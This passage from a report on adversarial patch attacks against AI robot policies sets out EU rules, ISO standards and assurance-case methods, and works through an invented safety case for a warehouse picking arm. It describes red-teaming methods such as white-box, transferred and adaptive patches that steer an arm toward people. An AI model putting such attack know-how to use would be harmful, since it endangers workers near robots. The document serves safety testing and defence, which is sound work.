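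Some robot policies may fall outside the high-risk rules. Under the amendment, software used solely for automation or convenience is not a safety component, but software whose failure would endanger health and safety is. A policy that picks goods seems to be automation, but if a patch test shows that the policy can drive an arm into a person, that is evidence that it is a safety component. The high-risk category also depends on whether the machine needs an outside assessment. The machinery law requires one for learned components with "self-evolving behaviour" that ensure safety functions. A learned person detector that triggers a protective stop is more likely to need one than a picking policy with separate safeguards, though a maker whose model has fixed weights would need legal advice on whether the model counts as self-evolving.

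The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) covers robots whether or not their AI is high-risk. It replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, though some copies still give the uncorrected date of 14 January. Robot arms already on the market before 20 January can still be sold, but any arm first placed on the market from that date must meet the new rules, even if its design is older.

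The regulation requires control systems to withstand, where appropriate, "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties leading to a hazardous situation". It doesn't mention adversarial examples, but a printed patch fits that wording well. The separate requirement to protect software and data against corruption fits less well, because a patch leaves the software intact and the camera accurately records what is in front of it.

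It is debatable whether a patch attack is "reasonably foreseeable". A maker could point out that nobody has reported one on a working robot, but an injured worker's lawyer could cite the published papers and how little a printer costs. Taylor Wessing (2026) advises makers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised standards exist, and also to consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability. On that advice, a maker who has never considered patches is in a weak position, while one who considered them and ruled them out because the robot works in a locked cell has a reasonable defence.

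In CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), trade groups asked the Commission to postpone the rules on software corruption and on logging software changes, because the relevant standards were not expected until late 2026. The July amendment did not include this delay. The groups did not list the rule on malicious attempts among the key provisions they objected to.

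### Standards and guidance

Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory, but customers and courts often treat them as the measure of good practice. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots in one part and their installation in another. The new edition includes limits on how hard a robot may press on different parts of the body, and adds cybersecurity requirements where a breach could affect safety. The standard has no test for patches, so a maker can follow it and still not know what the policy does when a patch comes into view, though the force and speed limits will restrict the damage.

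ISO/SAE 21434 (2021), a cybersecurity standard used by carmakers, requires them to list threats, rate how feasible and harmful each one is, and check that their countermeasures work. The analysis will include adversarial patches only if someone on the team thinks of them. UN Regulation No. 155, which is binding for new vehicles in the EU, requires sufficient testing of security measures before approval but does not specify a patch test. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers the safety of AI components in road vehicles and calls for an argument, backed by evidence, that each component meets its safety requirements.

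The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the latest edition of its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, in 2025. The taxonomy classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, and discusses physical attacks such as stickers on road signs. Testers can use it to check whether a list of attackers has gaps, but it isn't a test procedure.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Names this kind of attack | Requires a test | Pass mark for patches |
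|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Not yet applied to high-risk systems; will reach machinery only through new rules due by August 2028 | Yes | Testing under Article 9, but no particular patch test | None; the maker sets thresholds |
| Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Only as foreseeable malicious attempts | Risk assessment, but no particular patch test | None |
| ISO 10218 | Voluntary | No | Tests of safety functions | None; has limits on contact force |
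| ISO/SAE 21434 | Voluntary | No | Threat analysis and checks of countermeasures | None |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Covers robustness in general | Evidence for each AI component | None |
| NIST taxonomy | Voluntary guidance | Yes | No | None |

### What makers publish

Makers of robot models publish much more about ordinary performance than about attacks. Physical Intelligence's papers introducing $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$ report how well the policies perform tasks, including in homes they were not trained in. NVIDIA's 2025 paper on GR00T N1, a model for humanoid robots, also mainly reports task success. None of these papers reports results with an optimised patch in view.

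Google DeepMind released ASIMOV, a set of tests of whether a model recognises dangerous situations and instructions, with its 2025 report on Gemini Robotics. A model could do very well on these tests and still move wrongly when an adversarial patch is in view, because recognising that a knife is dangerous is a different ability from ignoring a printed pattern.

Makers of robot arms also publish useful evidence. Universal Robots, for example, lists its arms' safety functions and their reliability ratings. A company that builds a picking system can reuse those ratings in its own safety argument, but it must produce the evidence about the control policy.

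Makers may test for patches without publishing the results, since a detailed report could help attackers. A buyer can still ask for a summary under a confidentiality agreement. The summary should state the types of attacker tested, the model weights used, the controls, the number of trials on a real robot and the robot's worst result.

### How an assurance case works

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its top claim is too broad to test directly, so the writer divides it into smaller claims until a test result, a calculation or an inspection can support each one. The writer then explains why the evidence supports each claim. The writer also needs to record assumptions, because cases often fail when an assumption is wrong.

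Suppose the claim is that a sheet on the table cannot make a robot arm strike a worker, and the evidence is 299 rollouts without a strike. The argument then needs reasons to believe that the tested sheet was at least as harmful as one an attacker would make, and that the test site resembles the real one. Without those reasons, the rollouts are evidence only about a few days of laboratory testing.

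Researchers at the University of York published a method for machine-learning components in 2021, called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems). It has six stages, each with a pattern for the argument and a list of evidence. Applied to patches on a picking arm, they would work roughly like this:

1. **Scope.** Describe the site, the policy's task and the harm that a wrong movement could do after the other safeguards have acted.
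2. **Requirements.** Turn the safety goal into measurable requirements on the model. "The policy resists attacks" is too vague. A limit on how often a 26-centimetre sheet makes it command a movement towards the staff is measurable.
3. **Data.** Show that the training and test data cover the site's lighting, goods and clutter.
4. **Learning.** Justify the choice of model and training method, including any fine-tuning against patches.
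5. **Verification.** Test the finished model on data its developers did not use. For patches, this means a separate team computing new ones on the final weights.
6. **Deployment.** Show that the model still meets its requirements inside the complete robot, and plan how to notice errors in use.

AMLAS covers the learned component, but protection against a patch may come mostly from parts without a learned model. The safety case for the whole arm therefore has to include the safety controller, the sensors and the people on site. York's later method, SACE, is meant for complete autonomous systems.

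### An invented case for a picking arm

Everything in this case is invented, including the results. The arm is the one from the earlier examples, which sorts returned goods beside staff in a warehouse. Before testing, the maker writes down the top claim:

> At this warehouse, with the listed safeguards working, a printed pattern in view of the cameras does not cause the arm to injure a person.

The claim covers the four attackers selected for testing in the earlier plan: a visitor, a sender of goods, the owner of an identical arm and someone in a printed shirt. The patch test excludes remote attackers, posters and tampering for the reasons given in that plan. The maker also sets three limits in advance. The arm must not enter the staff's space in 299 full-speed rollouts with each of the strongest patches, the arm must not press on anything with a force of more than 110 newtons, and the gripper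 must not release a load outside the table and bins.

The safeguards include a speed cap of 50 centimetres per second, a force limit, and a presence sensor that stops the arm when someone reaches in. A safety controller that uses only the joint readings also stops the arm 10 centimetres short of the staff's space. An interlock keeps the gripper closed unless it is over the table or a bin.

A separate team uses the shipping weights to make 25 patches, after checking that its procedure breaks the original OpenVLA. To represent the visitor, it also makes transferred patches using several public models. The strongest transferred patch lowers simulated task success to 78%, with an interval of 74% to 82%. The worst patch overall is a white-box sheet that steers the arm towards the staff. The table compares it with a control sheet of random colours with the same average brightness. Brackets in the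 table give 95% intervals, or a one-sided 95% upper limit where no events occurred.

| Measure | Control sheet | Adversarial sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation: task success | 348 of 400, 87% (83–90%) | 212 of 400, 53% (48–58%) |
| Simulation, boundary off: entered the staff's space | 2 of 400, 0.5% (0.1–1.8%) | 48 of 400, 12% (9–16%) |
| Real arm: task success | 129 of 154, 84% (77–89%) | 181 of 299, 61% (55–66%) |
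| Real arm: safety controller stopped it at the boundary | 1 of 154, 0.6% (0.1–3.6%) | 31 of 299, 10% (7–14%) |
| Real arm: entered the staff's space | 0 of 154 (at most 1.9%) | 0 of 299 (at most 1.0%) |
| Real arm: item fell outside the table and bins | 1 of 154, 0.6% (0.1–3.6%) | 5 of 299, 1.7% (0.7–3.9%) |

The adversarial excess in task success is 34 points in simulation (interval 28 to 40) and 23 points on the real arm (interval 15 to 31), so the simulator probably overstates the damage. The policy is still plainly vulnerable, and the team has to state this in the case. The team also runs 299 real rollouts with the worst parcel label and 299 with the worst shirt, worn by a dummy, and the arm does not enter the staff's space in any of them.

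Those zeros are not enough to make the case on their own, since a rate just under 1% could still mean several entries a day. The main argument is that the boundary does not depend on the cameras. The team tests the boundary by replacing the policy's commands with worst-case ones. In 60 full-speed runs at the boundary with the heaviest permitted item, the arm overshoots by at most 6 centimetres, leaving 4 centimetres to spare. The highest contact force is 92 newtons, and the gripper never opens when commanded to do so in the wrong place.

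The controller can still fail, but it is rated at performance level d in the standard ISO 13849-1, a common rating for robot safety functions that means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Confirming that rate by running the arm would take about three million hours without a failure, so the maker relies on the controller's duplicated parts and the controller supplier's analysis. That analysis covers hardware faults, so the maker also has to show that nobody can change the boundary setting through the ordinary software.

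The five falling items are the main remaining risk. The interlock worked, but the arm moved so abruptly that the items slipped from a closed gripper. With the sheet in place all day, that could happen about 17 times in 1,000 picks. A falling tin could break a toe, and a falling knife could cause a more serious injury.

The maker's decision is to release the arm at this warehouse with four restrictions:

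- The arm handles no blades, glass or items over 300 grams.
- A solid screen separates the staff from the side where items fell.
- Visitors stay behind a barrier, and staff clear the tray between picks.
- If the controller stops the arm at the boundary three times within an hour, the arm stays off until someone has checked the table.

The last restriction can also serve as an alarm. In ordinary work, the arm reaches the boundary about twice in 1,000 picks. At 100 picks an hour, it would stop about 0.2 times an hour normally and about ten times an hour with the sheet present. If the stops occur independently, checking each hour's count would detect the sheet in over 99% of the hours it is present and cause a false halt in roughly one ordinary hour out of 900.

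A reviewer could still object that the 300-gram limit rests on a judgement about bruises rather than a test, and that a better attack might make the arm drop items more often. The screen and the ban on blades limit the injury even if the true drop rate is several times higher. For that reason I would accept the case, but only with the screen in place.

### A weak version of the same case

This version is also invented. It describes the same arm, and every sentence in it could be true:

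> We tested the arm against state-of-the-art adversarial patches. It completed 27 of 30 simulated tasks under attack. In three real-world trials, it worked normally beside a printed patch. The policy was adversarially trained, and an operator can press the emergency stop at any time. The arm is robust to adversarial patches and safe to deploy.

The reviewer should reject it, first because its last sentence says "robust" without specifying an attacker, patch size or site, so no result could contradict the claim. The evidence also has problems.

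| Statement | Why it isn't enough | What the reviewer should ask for |
|---|---|---|
| "State-of-the-art" patches | If they come from older papers, nobody fitted them to this policy | New white-box patches on the shipping weights, and proof that the procedure breaks a known weak policy |
| 27 of 30 tasks completed | The interval is 74% to 97%, and there is no control patch | Matched rollouts with control and adversarial patches |
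| Task success as the measure | The arm may have struck something in a successful rollout | Contact force, speed and entries into the staff's space |
| Three normal trials | The true failure rate could still be as high as 63% | Enough real rollouts for the limit the maker claims |
| Adversarial training | A new patch may defeat it, as happened to Xu and colleagues' defence | An adaptive attack on the trained policy |
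| An operator with an emergency stop | The arm can travel half a metre in the second it takes to react | Safeguards that act without the operator or the cameras |

For the last row, the reviewer can cite the Machinery Regulation, which describes emergency stops as "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them". The regulation also sets an order for reducing risk: removing the hazard by design, then adding protective measures, then warning the user about what remains. A maker who addresses patches only with a line in the manual has skipped the first two steps.

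### Choosing between release, restriction, retesting and refusal

An unrestricted release is appropriate when the evidence covers every site where customers may use the robot. That will be rare for an arm that works beside people, because one customer may use it in a locked room and another in a shop. An unrestricted release is easier to justify for a light robot that cannot hurt anyone, whatever commands it receives. Patches can then only disrupt its work, and the customer can decide how many failed picks to accept.

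Release with restrictions is suitable when a robot has a known weakness that the site can contain. Each restriction should address a specific test result, as the screen does for the falling items. The maker also has to check that people will follow the restriction. Staff would soon stop following a rule to inspect the table before every pick, whereas a barrier keeps working when they are busy.

Retesting is the right decision when the evidence neither supports nor refutes a claim. The attack may have been weak, the interval may include both safe and unsafe rates, or the real arm may have behaved differently from the simulated one. Before retesting, the maker should write down what the new test has to show.

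The maker should refuse release when a patch can cause serious injury and no available safeguard reliably prevents it. Suppose the invented arm had to hand scissors to staff. The boundary would have to let the arm reach the staff, and a force limit gives little protection against a sharp point. A higher average success rate would not justify release. The maker could redesign the task so that the arm puts the scissors in a tray, and then start a new safety case.

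The person who signs the decision to deploy should not be responsible for the release date. The record should also include any disagreement within the team, since a tester who thought the patches were too weak may turn out to be right.

### Changes that reopen the decision

A deployment decision applies to one version of the robot at one kind of site. A change can invalidate that decision even if it improves ordinary performance.

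| Change | Why the old result may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model weights | The new policy may have different weaknesses, and the old patches were not fitted to it | New white-box patches in simulation, then the static camera test and real rollouts |
| New camera, lens or camera position | Patches appear at a different size, angle and colour | The measurement of patch sizes, the static camera test and real rollouts |
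| New workspace or type of goods | Other people may have access, and a falling item may be heavier or sharper | The list of attackers, the safeguard tests and rollouts with the new layout |
| Newly published attack | The earlier attack may have missed a weakness | The new attack in simulation, then on the real arm if it does worse damage |
| Changed safety controller or settings | The argument may depend on the old limits | The worst-case commands, with all safeguards running together |
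| Incident or unexplained run of stops | An assumption in the case may be false | An investigation before the arm restarts, then the tests that the cause calls for |

Tae and Lee's DRIFT attack broke $\pi_{0.5}$ after weaker attacks had failed, and a publication like this should reopen a safety case. Any case that relied on the policy's resistance to patches then needed a new test. A case that relied on a boundary and a force limit would have been weakened less, because neither depends on what the policy does.

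This difference also affects how much testing each update needs. The invented case used 1,051 real rollouts, or about 35 hours of robot time at two minutes each. A maker that ships new weights every month may not want to repeat them all. If the safety controller is unchanged, its test results still apply, and the maker can concentrate on testing new patches in simulation and running a smaller set of real rollouts. Fifty-nine rollouts without an entry would support only the weaker 5% limit, but that may be enough to catch a fault in how the new policy and the old safeguards work together. If safety depends on the policy's own resistance to patches, the maker can't reduce testing in this way.

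The maker needs to know which version each arm is running. The Machinery Regulation will help by requiring machines to identify the software they need to operate safely, keep evidence of changes to it, and keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. High-risk systems already on the market when the AI Act's rules begin to apply will come under those rules only if they undergo "significant changes in their designs". The amendment's operative text does not specify whether new weights are such a change. A maker should retest after changing the weights either way, because a patch's effect depends on them.

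### Fixed pass marks or case-by-case judgement

Some people would prefer a simple rule, such as a minimum success rate under a standard set of patches. A fixed threshold lets buyers compare products, gives small makers a clear target, and prevents a company from choosing an easy threshold after seeing the results. Safety engineering already has many numerical limits, including those on contact force in ISO 10218, and robot makers aren't expected to work out for themselves how hard an arm may press on a hand.

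Assurance cases have failed badly before. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with a long record of flying was safe anyway. A robot maker who believes that nobody would bother with a patch attack could make the same mistake, and a well-written assurance case would hide it.

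The objection to a fixed pass mark is that a patch score depends on the attack as well as the robot. A contact force measurement means the same thing on every arm, but an 80% success rate under a patch means little unless the patch was a strong attack on that robot's policy. Makers can train on standard patches that are public and pass without resisting new ones. Even secret patches wouldn't be tailored to each product. The appropriate score also depends on where the robot works. An arm in a fenced cell could fail every task without hurting anyone, while one that feeds a patient could be unacceptable even with a 99% success rate.

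*Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes adjusting controls, including technical robustness and cybersecurity, in proportion to the risk. This approach favours case-by-case judgement and makes the result depend on the reviewer's skill. Few reviewers have experience with both robot safety and adversarial machine learning, and two of them could assess the invented arm and disagree about the falling items.

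The two approaches conflict less if the fixed rules apply to the test procedure and to physical harm. A standard could require white-box patches on the shipping weights, at least one adaptive attack, a control patch, real-robot trials and published intervals. It could also set limits on force and on entry into occupied space. The maker would then make its own case about the attackers, the site and the tolerable loss of work, because a single number makes little sense for these. The standard would still need revision as attacks improve, and robots that had already passed could fail the revised version.
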